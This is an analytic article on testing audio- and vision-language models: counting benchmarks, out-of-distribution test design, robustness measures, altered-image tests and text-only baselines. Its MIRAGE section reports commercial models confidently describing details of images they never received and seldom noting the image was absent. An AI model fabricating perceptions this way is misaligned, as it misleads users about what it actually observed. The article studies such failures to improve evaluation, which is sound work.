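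In *UNICBench* (2026), Rong, Han and colleagues asked for exact numbers instead of a choice between two answers. The benchmark covers images, text and audio, and its audio part has 2,905 questions about 2,069 recordings. Of the questions, 1,860 are about household sounds, such as barks and alarms, and 1,045 are about meetings, such as how many questions people asked. Two annotators counted independently, and the team settled any disagreements.

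The household sounds average only 1.56 events per clip, which makes a blind baseline very strong. If every clip has at least one event, a program that always answers "one" is off by an average of 0.56. Each clip with more than one event adds at least 1 to the total error, so at most 56% of the clips can be of this kind, and the program gets at least 44% exactly right. The table compares this program with the seven models that gave valid answers only for household sounds.

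| Answers from | Exactly right (%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Always "one" | at least 44 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-Audio-mini | 38.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-Audio | 33.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 32.4 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini Audio | 11.3 | 1.7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.0 | 3.2 |

No model clearly beats the program. The six other models that Rong and colleagues tested had average errors of 0.9 to 2.8 on the same sounds. All 13 models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may count better. However, a higher score on these clips could just mean that a model had learned to output "one" more often.

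The meetings are much harder, with an average count of about 82. Seven models produced no usable answers for them, partly because some files exceeded a 20-megabyte upload limit. This makes the benchmark's overall averages misleading. Qwen2.5-Omni's average error is 29.2 and GPT-Audio-mini's is 0.6, mainly because Qwen2.5-Omni attempted the meetings. Rong and colleagues call Qwen2.5-Omni's counting robust and accurate, but only 7.9% of its answers were exactly right.

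### Training on pulses and testing on recordings

If models count badly because they have had little practice, generated sounds are an easy way to give them more. Kim, Jun and colleagues tried this in *SpectCount* (2026). They first hid single, very short tones in clips and asked Audio Flamingo 3 whether there was "any short sound". The model often missed tones near the beginning of the clip and in certain frequency ranges.

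The team then trained the model to count pulses in 30-second clips. Each clip contains between one and ten pulses, which are sine waves lasting 40 to 160 milliseconds, in faint white noise. A program places the pulses at random times, at least 40 milliseconds apart, and chooses each one's pitch from 128 frequencies. It makes new clips throughout training, so the model has no fixed collection to memorise. The team froze the original network and trained small added matrices with 26 million parameters, about 0.3% of the model's size.

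The random settings also remove an easy shortcut by making total sound energy a poor guide to the number of pulses. A pulse's energy is proportional to its duration and the square of its amplitude, which varies from 0.1 to 0.9, so one loud, long pulse can have about 32 times the energy of ten quiet, short ones combined.

The training contained no recordings, but scores rose on all four benchmarks the team tried, which cover speech, music and everyday sounds. The table gives Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy in per cent.

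| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMAU, 1,000-question sample | 73.9 | 78.4 |
| MMAU, 9,000-question test | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| MMAR | 52.9 | 56.3 |
| MMSU | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| AIR-Bench | 64.2 | 64.9 |

Kim and colleagues saved a version of the model every 20 training steps and kept the one that scored highest on the 9,000-question test. Choosing it this way should inflate the gain on that test, yet the gain is only 1.4 points, so the 4.5-point gain on the smaller sample probably overstates the benefit. The other three benchmarks give better evidence because they weren't used to choose the version.

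Qwen2-Audio improved by more, from 40.1% to 45.7% on MMAR and from 48.4% to 54.2% on MMSU. But its previously published score on MMSU was 53.3%, about five points higher than the team's baseline, so some of the MMSU gain may have come from how the model handled their prompt.

Training on synthetic clips improved results on recordings, particularly for chords, rhythm and the sequence of sounds in speech, all of which require a listener to separate short events. These gains don't fit the view that such training teaches only the generator's patterns, such as the exact shape of a pulse's edges. If it did, accuracy would be high on new pulses from the same program but wouldn't improve on anything else.

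Two further experiments on the smaller MMAU sample help to explain the gains. Training the model only to detect whether a pulse was present raised its score by 0.8 points, while training it to count pulses at a single frequency raised it by 3.3. The counting task seems to matter more than exposure to pulses alone. Training only the text backbone gave 77.0%, compared with 75.2% for training only the encoder. This fits the evidence from SonicBench that some encoders retain information the rest of the model doesn't use.

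Even so, higher benchmark scores don't prove better audio perception, because Foo and colleagues found that Audio Flamingo 3 can answer many of MMAU's questions from the text alone. Part of the improvement may have come from better guessing, in which case training on pulses would also have raised the model's score without audio. Kim and colleagues don't report testing the trained model without audio.

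They also don't show that the model became better at counting recorded events such as knocks. The model got worse at counting speakers, the closest task they discuss. They suggest that closer attention to fine detail interferes with recognising whole speakers. Another possibility is that the model learned to count bursts of sound. Two people who speak five times each produce ten bursts, so counting bursts would give ten instead of two. If so, the sceptic is partly right, because the model would have applied a rule learned from the pulses to a task where it doesn't work.

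### Clips that expose an estimate

When sounds are evenly spaced, a model can get the right number without keeping a tally, because

$$\text{count} = \text{rate} \times \text{duration}$$

If all the clips in a test have the same rate or the same duration, a model can work out the number of sounds from the other quantity without counting. The next table shows the answers that five hypothetical models would give for a series of knocks. The first uses a fixed rate of one knock per second. The second calculates the rate from the gap between the first two knocks and uses a fixed duration of six seconds. The third multiplies that calculated rate by the clip's real duration. The fourth always gives the usual answer, six, and the fifth counts the knocks.

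| Clip | Duration only | Rate only | Rate × duration | Usual answer | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 knocks, 1 second apart, 6 seconds | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Faster, same count: 6 knocks, ½ second apart, 3 seconds | 3 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| More knocks, same duration: 12 knocks, ½ second apart, 6 seconds | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Unusual count: 23 knocks, 1 second apart, 23 seconds | 23 | 6 | 23 | 6 | 23 |
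| Irregular: 9 knocks, first two ½ second apart, 6 seconds | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 9 |

Changing the tempo while keeping the count fixed reveals models that rely on duration alone or rate alone. A model that relies on duration alone also fails when the count changes and the duration stays fixed, as does one that always outputs six. Multiplying rate by duration gives the right count for any evenly spaced clip, so only irregular spacing reveals a model that does this. The calculation is a sensible way to get the answer for a metronome, but it isn't a tally and would fail on a dog that barks at random.

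Unusual counts matter because everyday sounds occur in typical numbers. Clocks strike between one and twelve times, so a recording edited to strike thirteen tests whether a model counts the strikes or relies on its knowledge of clocks. Tests should also go beyond the counts used in training. SpectCount's clips already have irregularly spaced pulses and a fixed length, but none contains more than ten pulses. A test with 15 would show whether the model had learned a counting procedure that works beyond the counts in its training data.

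The knocks must also be far enough apart for the model to register them separately. Two knocks 20 milliseconds apart could fall within one of Audio Flamingo 3's 40-millisecond vectors. A wrong count would then not be evidence that the model is unable to count.

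## Building a test with unfamiliar sounds

Asking a model to count 15 pulses when its training clips held at most ten is a small out-of-distribution test. It is useful because the rival explanations predict different answers. A model that keeps a tally should answer 15, while one that has only learned to choose among ten familiar answers should give ten or fewer. Many tests with unfamiliar sounds don't separate the explanations in this way. A model may score lower on new recordings simply because the recordings are noisier or the questions are harder.

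### Choosing what to change

The tester should first write down the possible explanations for a high score and what each one predicts for the new recordings. Suppose a model recognises animals almost perfectly in recordings where dogs usually bark near traffic. If it relies on the traffic, it should label a cat beside a busy road as a dog, whereas a model that perceives the miaow should still answer "cat". Dogs barking in a quiet field would be a weaker test, because a model that relied on traffic would have to guess and would sometimes be right.

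The table compares four ways to make the sounds unfamiliar.

| Change | Example | What it can expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld values | Train on one to ten pulses, test on 15 | Answers that hold only in the training range | Similar training clips may still lead to the right answer |
| Withheld combinations | Train on dogs near traffic and cats indoors, then swap the settings | Reliance on the setting | Covers only the combinations the tester thought of |
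| New source | Barks that other people recorded with other equipment | Reliance on anything peculiar to the old source | Many things change at once |
| Paired clips | One recording with its bark replaced by a miaow, and again with only its lorry replaced | Reliance on one chosen property | Editing can leave audible marks |

A withheld value should belong to a property that affects the answer. With the 720-clip beep program, that means withholding a particular beep count, since a lookup table can still answer correctly when a pitch is missing.

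When a test withholds only certain combinations of sounds, the model has already heard each sound, so an unfamiliar sound can't explain a failure. Recordings from a new source can differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a model fails on them. *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (2026) argues for small, controlled speech sets because the large noisy ones vary the speaker, the equipment and the surroundings together. A new source is still the best guide to how a model will do in practice.

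Paired clips come closest to isolating a cause. To check whether the model is reacting to marks left by the editing, the tester can replace the bark with another dog's bark. This edit is just as artificial, but it shouldn't change the model's answer.

### Swapping the backgrounds

In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) built a test from changed combinations of sounds. They mixed a target sound, such as coughing, with an unrelated background, such as church bells, which they made 8 decibels quieter. Annotators rejected mixtures in which, for example, the background drowned out the target, leaving 16,378 of 50,116.

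A classifier received a few labelled examples of each target class and then labelled new clips. In the matched condition, the new clips had the same backgrounds as their class's examples. In the swapped condition, their backgrounds differed from those examples and could also occur with other classes. Both conditions used the same number of classes, examples and test clips.

The table shows accuracy with five examples per class, using vectors from four large pretrained networks. The nearest-average method averages the five example vectors in each class and assigns each new clip to the class with the closest average. Proto-LP also compares all the test clips with one another and spreads labels between similar ones.

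| Source of the vectors | Nearest average: matched / swapped | Proto-LP: matched / swapped |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 95.3 / 87.0 | 97.4 / 95.7 |
| AST | 95.9 / 87.4 | 97.6 / 95.1 |
| AudioMAE | 93.1 / 80.0 | 97.5 / 95.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 94.7 / 85.0 | 98.2 / 96.7 |

The least robust of the 11 methods lost between 14 and 19 points on the same vectors. The networks had evidently kept enough information to identify the target, and how the classifier used that information strongly affected whether the background misled it. However, Proto-LP has the unusual advantage of comparing each recording with a whole batch of similar ones, which someone who wants to label a single recording doesn't have.

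In tests with smaller networks, Abu Ayoub and colleagues also removed the background from the new clips. Accuracy was lower than with matched backgrounds but higher than with swapped ones, which suggests that familiar backgrounds had helped and unfamiliar ones had misled. They then made the test harder by reusing every background from one class's examples in the test clips of all the other classes. A model that relies on backgrounds should then choose particular wrong answers rather than guess, and the losses in accuracy did grow.

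### Holding difficulty constant

Everything except the planned change should stay the same, including the wording of the questions, the number of options and how often each answer is correct. This is easy to get wrong. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models*, Baranger and Maison (2025) trained 40 small networks to recognise 35 spoken commands. They tested the networks on speech from two other sources, but one contained only 12 of the commands and the other only ten. A change in accuracy could therefore come from the new speakers or the different mix of words.

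Their tests with added noise are better matched, because they all use the same 11,000 recordings of commands. The table gives the lowest error rate any network achieved with spectrogram input.

| Training | No noise | Noises used in training | New recordings of similar noises | Noises from another collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 2.7 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| Speech with noise | 2.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

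All the noises were new to the networks trained on clean speech, so the first row shows how hard each set is. The noises from the other collection are the easiest of the three for these networks but the hardest for the networks trained with noise. Difficulty alone can't explain this, so part of the benefit of training with noise must be specific to the noises used. But much of the benefit carries over, since errors on the other collection still fell by half.

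A tester can extend this idea by finding the most similar training clip for each test clip and plotting accuracy against similarity. As similarity decreases, accuracy should fall steadily for a model that matches stored clips and stay roughly level for one that perceives the relevant property. The tester needs at least two measures of similarity, because different measures found different matches in the searches for copied sounds. It also helps to train a simple classifier to tell the familiar set from the unfamiliar one. The classifier should succeed when it uses the property that the tester changed and fail when it uses anything else, whereas easy separation of any kind would invalidate a membership test.

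Both the familiar and unfamiliar sets need a text-only baseline. If a text-only model scores 60% on the familiar questions and 35% on the unfamiliar ones, a fall in the full model's score may only mean that the new questions are harder to guess from the text. People should also answer both sets without knowing which is which. Their scores show how much harder the new sounds are for a listener, and their disagreements with the official answers can expose wrong labels.

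### An invented example with 400 items

Suppose that a test has 400 familiar clips and 400 unfamiliar ones, with four options per question. A model scores 96% on the familiar clips and 71% on the unfamiliar ones, while people score 98% and 96%. All these numbers are invented. The standard error of the model's 25-point drop is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96\times 0.04}{400}+\frac{0.71\times 0.29}{400}}\approx 0.025$$

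A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the drop is probably between 20 and 30 points. Difficulty for human listeners explains about 2 points of the drop, which leaves 23. If the human scores also come from 400 answers per set, the 95% interval for the remaining drop is about 18 to 28 points.

Subtracting points is a slightly crude way to allow for difficulty, because people scored near 100%, where a large relative increase in errors lowers accuracy by only a few points. Their odds of making an error roughly doubled. If the model's odds had also doubled, its accuracy would have fallen from 96% to 92%. Difficulty would then explain about 4 points of the drop instead of 2, which still leaves most of it unexplained.

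The interval also assumes that the 400 clips are independent. Testers often cut several clips from one recording, and a model that fails on one of them will tend to fail on the others. With m clips per recording and a correlation of r between their results, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\,r$$

With ten clips from each of 40 recordings and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and the interval widens to 16–34 points. It still excludes zero, but the interval around a drop of 8 points no longer would.

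This result would be evidence that 96% greatly overstates how well the model handles this kind of unfamiliar sound. It wouldn't show that the model had memorised its training clips, since a shortcut or an encoder that represents the new sounds badly could cause the same drop. The obvious next steps would be paired clips and linear probes.

The model could also still perceive a good deal. Guessing gives 25%, so a model would score 71% if it knew the answers to about 61% of the items and guessed the rest. If the unfamiliar clips differ only in, say, the breed of dog, we can't use the result to predict how the model would do with a new microphone. Likewise, a model whose score didn't drop would have shown that it can handle only the one change tested.

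### Comparing the drop with other models

A 25-point drop may be typical of models with similar scores or unusually bad. Effective robustness is a measure of this, which Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced for image classifiers. They tested 204 models and found that accuracy on the standard test usually predicted accuracy on new images very well. They fitted a line to the ordinary models, which gives an expected accuracy on the new images, β, for any accuracy on the standard test. A model's effective robustness is the difference between its actual and expected accuracy on the new images:

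$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets, but it loses 14 points instead of 5. Taori and colleagues fit their line on a logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Suppose the line lowers every model's logit by 0.7. A model with 80% on the standard test should then get 66.5% on the new images, so the first model, which gets 75%, has an effective robustness of +8.5 points. A model with 90% should get 81.7%, so the second, which gets 76%, has an effective robustness of −5.7 points.

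A training method can raise effective robustness just by making a model worse on the standard test, because that lowers the accuracy expected on the new images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes accuracy on the new images. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

The measure works only if a line exists. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found one for many more image datasets, with exceptions. Baranger and Maison looked for one in their speech-command networks. Accuracy without noise explained 71% of the variation in accuracy with noise among networks trained on clean speech, and more than 87% among those trained with noise. The relationship was weaker for speech from new sources. It almost disappeared when the networks used features from HuBERT, because they all scored about equally well.

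Baranger and Maison used their own robustness score instead of effective robustness. For each network, they divided the gap between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy before a change in training by the gap afterwards. They then averaged these ratios and subtracted one. Training with environmental noise scored 30.41 on one new source of speech, even though accuracy fell on average. The average ratio becomes enormous when even one network's gap shrinks almost to zero, so the 30.41 is poor evidence of a large improvement.

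Effective robustness also compares models only with one another. In the invented example, if other models that scored 96% on the familiar clips averaged 70% on the unfamiliar ones, the model that scored 71% would look slightly better than expected. But all of them might rely on the same shortcut, so the comparison with people is still necessary.

### From birdsong to orcas

Some networks transfer to very unfamiliar sounds. Perch 2.0, an audio encoder from Google, learned to recognise 14,597 species from over 1.5 million recordings. Most of the species are birds, and nearly all the recordings come from land. *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks* (Burns, Harrell and colleagues, 2025) reports around a dozen whale and dolphin recordings in the training data, mostly made with phones above the water. *Perch 2.0* (2025), the earlier paper on the model, reports a few dozen.

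Burns and colleagues tested the encoder on underwater recordings from the northeastern Pacific. One task was to distinguish five ecotypes of orca, which are locally adapted populations of the same species. Perch 2.0 had no labels for these, so the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained a logistic regression on its vectors for 16 labelled clips of each ecotype. They tested this classifier on the remaining clips and averaged the results over five random choices of training clips.

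| Encoder | Trained on | Parameters (millions) | AUC for orca ecotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perch 2.0 | Mostly birds, also other land animals | 101.8 | 0.945 |
| BirdNET 2.3 | Birds and frogs | 20.0 | 0.933 |
| Perch 1.0 | Birds | 23.9 | 0.931 |
| SurfPerch | Birds and coral reefs | 24.2 | 0.903 |
| AVES-bio | General audio | 94.4 | 0.879 |
| BirdAVES | General audio and birds | 315.4 | 0.865 |
| Google's whale model | Whales | 4.1 | 0.821 |

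The whale model is by far the smallest, which may have limited its performance. But size can't explain the whole ranking, since BirdAVES is the largest and came second to last. Perch 2.0's narrow lead over BirdNET means little, partly because its developers had used these tasks to choose between versions of the model. Several networks trained mainly on birds beat the whale model, which is a more interesting result. Burns and colleagues suggest that telling thousands of similar birds apart forces a network to keep fine acoustic detail, and that birds and whales produce sound in similar ways. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them.

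The labelled orca clips matter a great deal. The whale model's own classifier had an AUC of only 0.612 on the Pacific recordings, while a new classifier trained on the same model's vectors reached 0.954 at telling humpbacks from orcas. The researchers suspect that the original classifier had adapted too closely to a particular microphone.

The new classifiers could have a similar weakness. The orca recordings come from several organisations with different underwater microphones, and if each organisation recorded mainly certain ecotypes, a classifier could tell ecotypes apart partly by recognising the equipment. Although orcas are out-of-distribution for Perch 2.0, the small classifier trained on clips from the same collection as the test clips. Stricter tests would be to withhold all the recordings from one organisation during training, or to compare against a blind baseline trained on stretches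 of recording without any calls. Burns and colleagues report neither. The result is good evidence that training on birds produces features useful for whales, but not that a model can identify unfamiliar whales without training on examples of them.

### Withheld species in BEANS-Next

In October 2026 the Earth Species Project, which studies animal communication, published a benchmark called BEANS-Next and an accompanying training set called ROOTS. In *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*, Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues (2026) describe 44 million pairs of audio and text from 6.5 million clips, some of them animal calls that software mixed into artificial scenes. They started from NatureLM-audio, an audio-language model for animal sounds, and trained four versions, each on one group of tasks. The Earth Species Project's *Broadening Audio-Language Capabilities for Bioacoustics* (2026) highlights a rise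 from 28.7% to 97.9% in matching a sound to its description.

The table compares that result with results from three tests that are less familiar to the trained versions. The second column gives the best result from any model that received no audio. The first three rows show accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 25. The last row shows the average error in hertz, so lower is better.

| Test | Best without audio | Before ROOTS | Qwen3-Omni | After ROOTS |
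|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from field notes | 43.2 | 28.7 | 43.6 | 97.9 |
| Expert descriptions of crow calls | 38.0 | 30.0 | 47.0 | 27.5 |
| Matching recordings of withheld species | 25.2 | 27.0 | 48.0 | 65.0 |
| Pitch of spotted hyena calls (Hz) | 79 | 360 | 208 | 125 |

The gain on descriptions disappeared when the descriptions came from crow experts. A language model wrote both the field-note questions and the similar training questions from notes in the same archive. The crow questions use experts' wording, and all four options describe calls of one species. This may make them harder, but Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo Next did about equally well on both sets, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a 70-point gap.

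The trained version may have learned how this language model tends to phrase a correct description. Testing it on the field-note questions without audio would help check this, but Plachouras and colleagues ran no-audio tests only on existing models.

They interpret the pitch result as a sign that the model learned a way of measuring pitch that it can apply to new species. The evidence is weak, because the withheld set contains only spotted hyenas and a text-only model with no recording had a smaller error. A model can do well on a single species by always giving a number close to that species' usual pitch. The evidence would be stronger if the model's estimates rose and fell with the actual pitch from one hyena call to the next. On the species in its pitch training, the trained model was off by 253 Hz, compared with over 4,000 Hz for the text-only model. The trained model clearly uses the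 sound there, though it could be recognising the species and recalling a typical pitch.

The matching test is the best evidence that a gain holds on species withheld from training. The model receives four example recordings, each of a different species, and must pick the one that matches the species in a fifth. The score rose from 27% to 65%, and with 200 questions the 95% interval for the new score is about 58% to 72%. Models without audio stayed at chance. However, few people record rare species, so the matching recordings may share a microphone or a location, and the paper doesn't mention a check for this.

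Even this gain is for new species in a familiar task, because the version tested had trained on thousands of artificial questions that also involved comparing a sound with examples. The crow descriptions are closer to a new task, and the model didn't improve there. In another test with examples, its score on gibbon calls rose from 0.176 to 0.243, where 1 is perfect, but a text-only model scored 0.246.

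### When the sounds stop being unfamiliar

A tester can call a sound unfamiliar only by comparing it with the training data, which many commercial developers don't publish. Recordings made after a model's training ended, like the parliamentary speeches from June 2026, are certainly new, but they may closely resemble older ones. Tests with paired clips depend less on novelty, because replacing a bark with a miaow should change the answer even if the model trained on the original recording.

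Some changes also remove the information that a model needs. If heavy noise covers a bark completely, a wrong answer isn't a failure of perception. Testing people usually reveals this problem, but not always. Many people would easily hear an insect calling at 12,000 Hz, but an encoder that receives 16,000 measurements per second can't represent frequencies above 8,000 Hz, so the model would not receive the call. To check for this, a tester can train a simple classifier on some of the unfamiliar clips, as the model receives them, and test it on the rest. If the classifier does well, the input contains useful information, though the classifier may also be relying on a shortcut.

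Test sets can also enter the training data of later models. ROOTS now draws on the collection of orca recordings that Burns and colleagues used, and on the Watkins collection of marine mammal sounds, which earlier tests of Perch 2.0 had used. Neither collection can supply unfamiliar whale sounds for testing a model trained on ROOTS. BEANS-Next shares no recordings with ROOTS, but it is public, so other developers could train on it. Private test sets, like those for speech recognition, prevent this but limit outside scrutiny. A program can keep generating new clips to replace the old ones, but this stops helping once developers train on its output.

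## The same tests in image and video models

Paired tests are easier to build for pictures than for sounds because an image editor can add a fifth leg to a dog and leave the rest of the picture almost unchanged. Researchers use these tests on vision-language models, which join a language model to an image encoder much as audio-language models join one to an audio encoder. High scores on images, like high scores on sounds, may come from memorised patterns or from robust perception.

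### A dog with five legs

A model that is shown an ordinary dog and answers that it has four legs may have counted them or recalled a fact about dogs. Showing it a dog with five legs helps distinguish the two, because a model that relies on recall should still answer "four" rather than "five".

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. An image generator drew well-known animals from the side and then added one leg to each. After people rejected the unclear pictures, 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals remained. The team also altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

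The models answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. On the main test, their average accuracy was 17.05% across seven kinds of picture and only 2.12% for animals. The 17.05% average overstates their performance because it includes optical illusions, half of which were unaltered. The questions about illusions had yes-or-no answers, and the models scored 51%, about the same as guessing. The average for the other six kinds was 11.4%.

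The wrong answers are more informative than a low score, which could just mean that the models count badly. For animals, 94% of the wrong answers were the usual number of legs. If the models were only miscounting, they should also answer "six" fairly often for a five-legged dog.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, using 554 pairs of pictures. On questions with four options, the models averaged 91.6% for ordinary pictures and 49.5% for altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

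These two averages give a rough estimate of how often the models recall. Suppose a model recalls the usual number for a share r of the pictures and counts on the rest with accuracy c. Recall is always right on ordinary pictures and always wrong on altered ones, so

$$A_{\text{ordinary}} = r + (1-r)c, \qquad A_{\text{altered}} = (1-r)c, \qquad r = A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{altered}}$$

This puts r at about 42% and c at about 85%. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures, close to the estimate. The usual number made up 77% of their errors, but would have made up only a third if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options.

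The formula assumes that models count equally well in both kinds of picture, which is only roughly true. The models gave the usual number about 65% of the time when the editor had removed a part, but only 22–36% of the time when it had added one. In ordinary photographs, a dog's fourth leg is often hidden behind another, so it is usually sensible to assume that it exists. But people did not have this trouble with these pictures.

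Accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when there were two parts to count, but 20% when there were seven or more. Ordinary pictures showed no such decline. Larger numbers of parts are harder to count but no harder to recall, so much of the high score on ordinary pictures probably comes from recall.

### Why a missing-image test would miss this

"How many legs does this animal have?" is hard to answer without a picture, because the animal could be a dog or a hen. But a model that has recognised a dog in the picture can answer correctly without looking at its legs. Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "parrot" with "animal", made almost no difference, which suggests that the picture itself triggers the recall.

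The rest of the picture also contributes to the models' errors. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. Similarly, some speech recognisers copied fewer of a benchmark's mistakes when researchers shortened the clips. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, perhaps because an unblurred leg still shows what kind of animal it belongs to.

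Vo and colleagues also trained linear probes on image encoders, and the probes identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. As with pitch and duration in some audio encoders, the information was available but the complete models didn't use it.

General knowledge can't explain all of the errors. In one task, a program drew new grids of dots or tally marks in a regular pattern and changed one cell in each. The models reported that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers continued the pattern from the surrounding cells. An audio-language model could make the same mistake when a regular series of knocks contains one extra knock.

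*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their accuracy on the altered animals from Vo and colleagues rose from zero to between 22% and 35%, but the benefit didn't extend to other objects. Audio Flamingo 3's training on artificial pulses produced broader gains.

### Newer models on altered pictures

Scores on the original test have risen. The best of the original five models scored 20.25, whereas a table from ByteDance lists scores between 21.4 and 77.4 for several models. In *Seed 2.0 Official Launch*, ByteDance claims an industry-leading result for its Seed2.0 models. The newer figures are ByteDance's own and the test is public, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar pictures.

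*CounterCount* shows that the problem persists. Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, did better on the altered pictures, scoring 64.6%. The difference between 17% in 2025 and 49.5% in 2026 doesn't measure progress, because the two tests use different pictures and question formats.

Those results are from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four open models added only 3.8 points on average. Alzahrani and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5 with reasoning on. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts added 4.3 points.

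### A video joined to itself

To count objects in a video, a model must recognise the ones it has already counted. *Cambrian-S* (2025) introduced a video model of that name and two tests of "spatial supersensing". In one test, the model has to count the different objects of one type, such as chairs, in a long video tour of several rooms.

Cambrian-S predicts each next frame. When a frame differs a lot from the prediction, the software treats it as the start of a new room. It saves the count for the finished segment, clears its memory and starts again. At the end it adds up the counts from all the segments. This works as long as the camera never returns to a room, which is always the case in this test.

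Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, broke that assumption by joining each ten-minute video to copies of itself. If a tour shows 20 chairs, three plays of it still show 20 different chairs. A model that starts counting again each time will report about 60. In general, if the model counts c objects in one play, its answer after k plays will be roughly

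$$\hat{N}_k \approx k\,c$$

even though the correct answer stays the same. Cambrian-S behaved much like this, and its counts rose roughly in proportion to the number of plays. Its accuracy score fell from 42.0% on the original videos to 3.6% after two extra copies and zero after five. Accuracy on ordinary videos of similar length didn't collapse, so length wasn't the cause.

The rising counts are better evidence than the score of zero. The scoring method gives no credit for an answer that is off by half or more, so a model that counted every chair correctly, but counted them all again on each play, would also score zero after three plays.

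The fault lies in the procedure for adding up the segments. Its developers wrote in a rule that holds only in the test, whereas a network usually learns its shortcuts from data. The network itself might be able to recognise a room from ten minutes earlier, but clearing the memory prevents this. The experiment also covers only one system from 2025, so it can't show how common the fault is in newer video models.

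Udandarao and colleagues printed a reply from the developers of Cambrian-S, who considered the experiments sound and acknowledged that the failure on repeated videos is a known limitation of this counting method. The developers disagreed about the other test. In that test, four frames of a long video show the same out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, in different settings, and the model has to put the settings in order.

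For that test, Udandarao and colleagues built a baseline called NoSense. It checks one frame per second with a network that matches images to text, keeps the four frames that best match "teddy bear", and compares them with the answer options. It doesn't track objects or use a language model. On ten-minute videos, it scored 98.3%, compared with 45.0% for Cambrian-S.

The developers replied that hiding phrases in a long document is still a reasonable way to test how well a language model reads, even though a search function can find them. They had also intended that a model shouldn't know the question while watching the video, a condition that NoSense breaks. Both are fair points about how to use the test, but a high score can be evidence of spatial understanding only if the tester rules out this kind of search. Udandarao and colleagues argue that Cambrian-S itself uses the question to retrieve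 frames.

### Questions about images that never arrived

Researchers have known for years that models can answer many questions about pictures from the text alone. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts how this inflated early scores and led to more balanced sets of questions. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the problem remains in four commercial models from 2025 by removing the images from six benchmarks without mentioning this in the prompts. They report that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average.

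That figure has the same weakness as the text-prior rate for sound because it includes correct guesses. For three benchmarks, the paper gives enough numbers to correct for guessing. Each cell in the table below shows accuracy with the image, accuracy without it, and the share of above-chance accuracy that remains without it, all in per cent.

| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
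|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 61.5 / 43.8 / 57 | 63.5 / 44.9 / 57 | 68.8 / 32.1 / 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 65.5 / 43.9 / 52 | 65.9 / 49.2 / 64 | 77.8 / 37.9 / 31 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25 | 76.0 / 47.9 / 45 | 68.0 / 49.6 / 57 | 81.0 / 44.6 / 35 |

Gemini 3 Pro seems to depend much less on the text than the other two models, although it may also have refused more often when the image was missing. Its results don't fit the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. These figures may come from a different run than the one behind the claim.

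The strongest evidence in the paper comes from another blind baseline, a text-only model with three billion parameters that Asadi and colleagues trained on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every commercial model they tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Patterns in the questions and answers must have been enough to produce these scores without images. Training a text-only model on an audio benchmark's training questions would be an equally severe check.

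On 200 questions with no images, the commercial models often didn't mention that the image was missing, and they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. GPT-5.1 also scored lower when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that assumes it has an image can draw on hidden patterns in the benchmark, though the instruction may have just made GPT-5.1 more cautious. Either way, a baseline that asks for a guess may underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone. Testers of audio-language models could report scores for both prompts.

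### The trouble with deleting guessable questions

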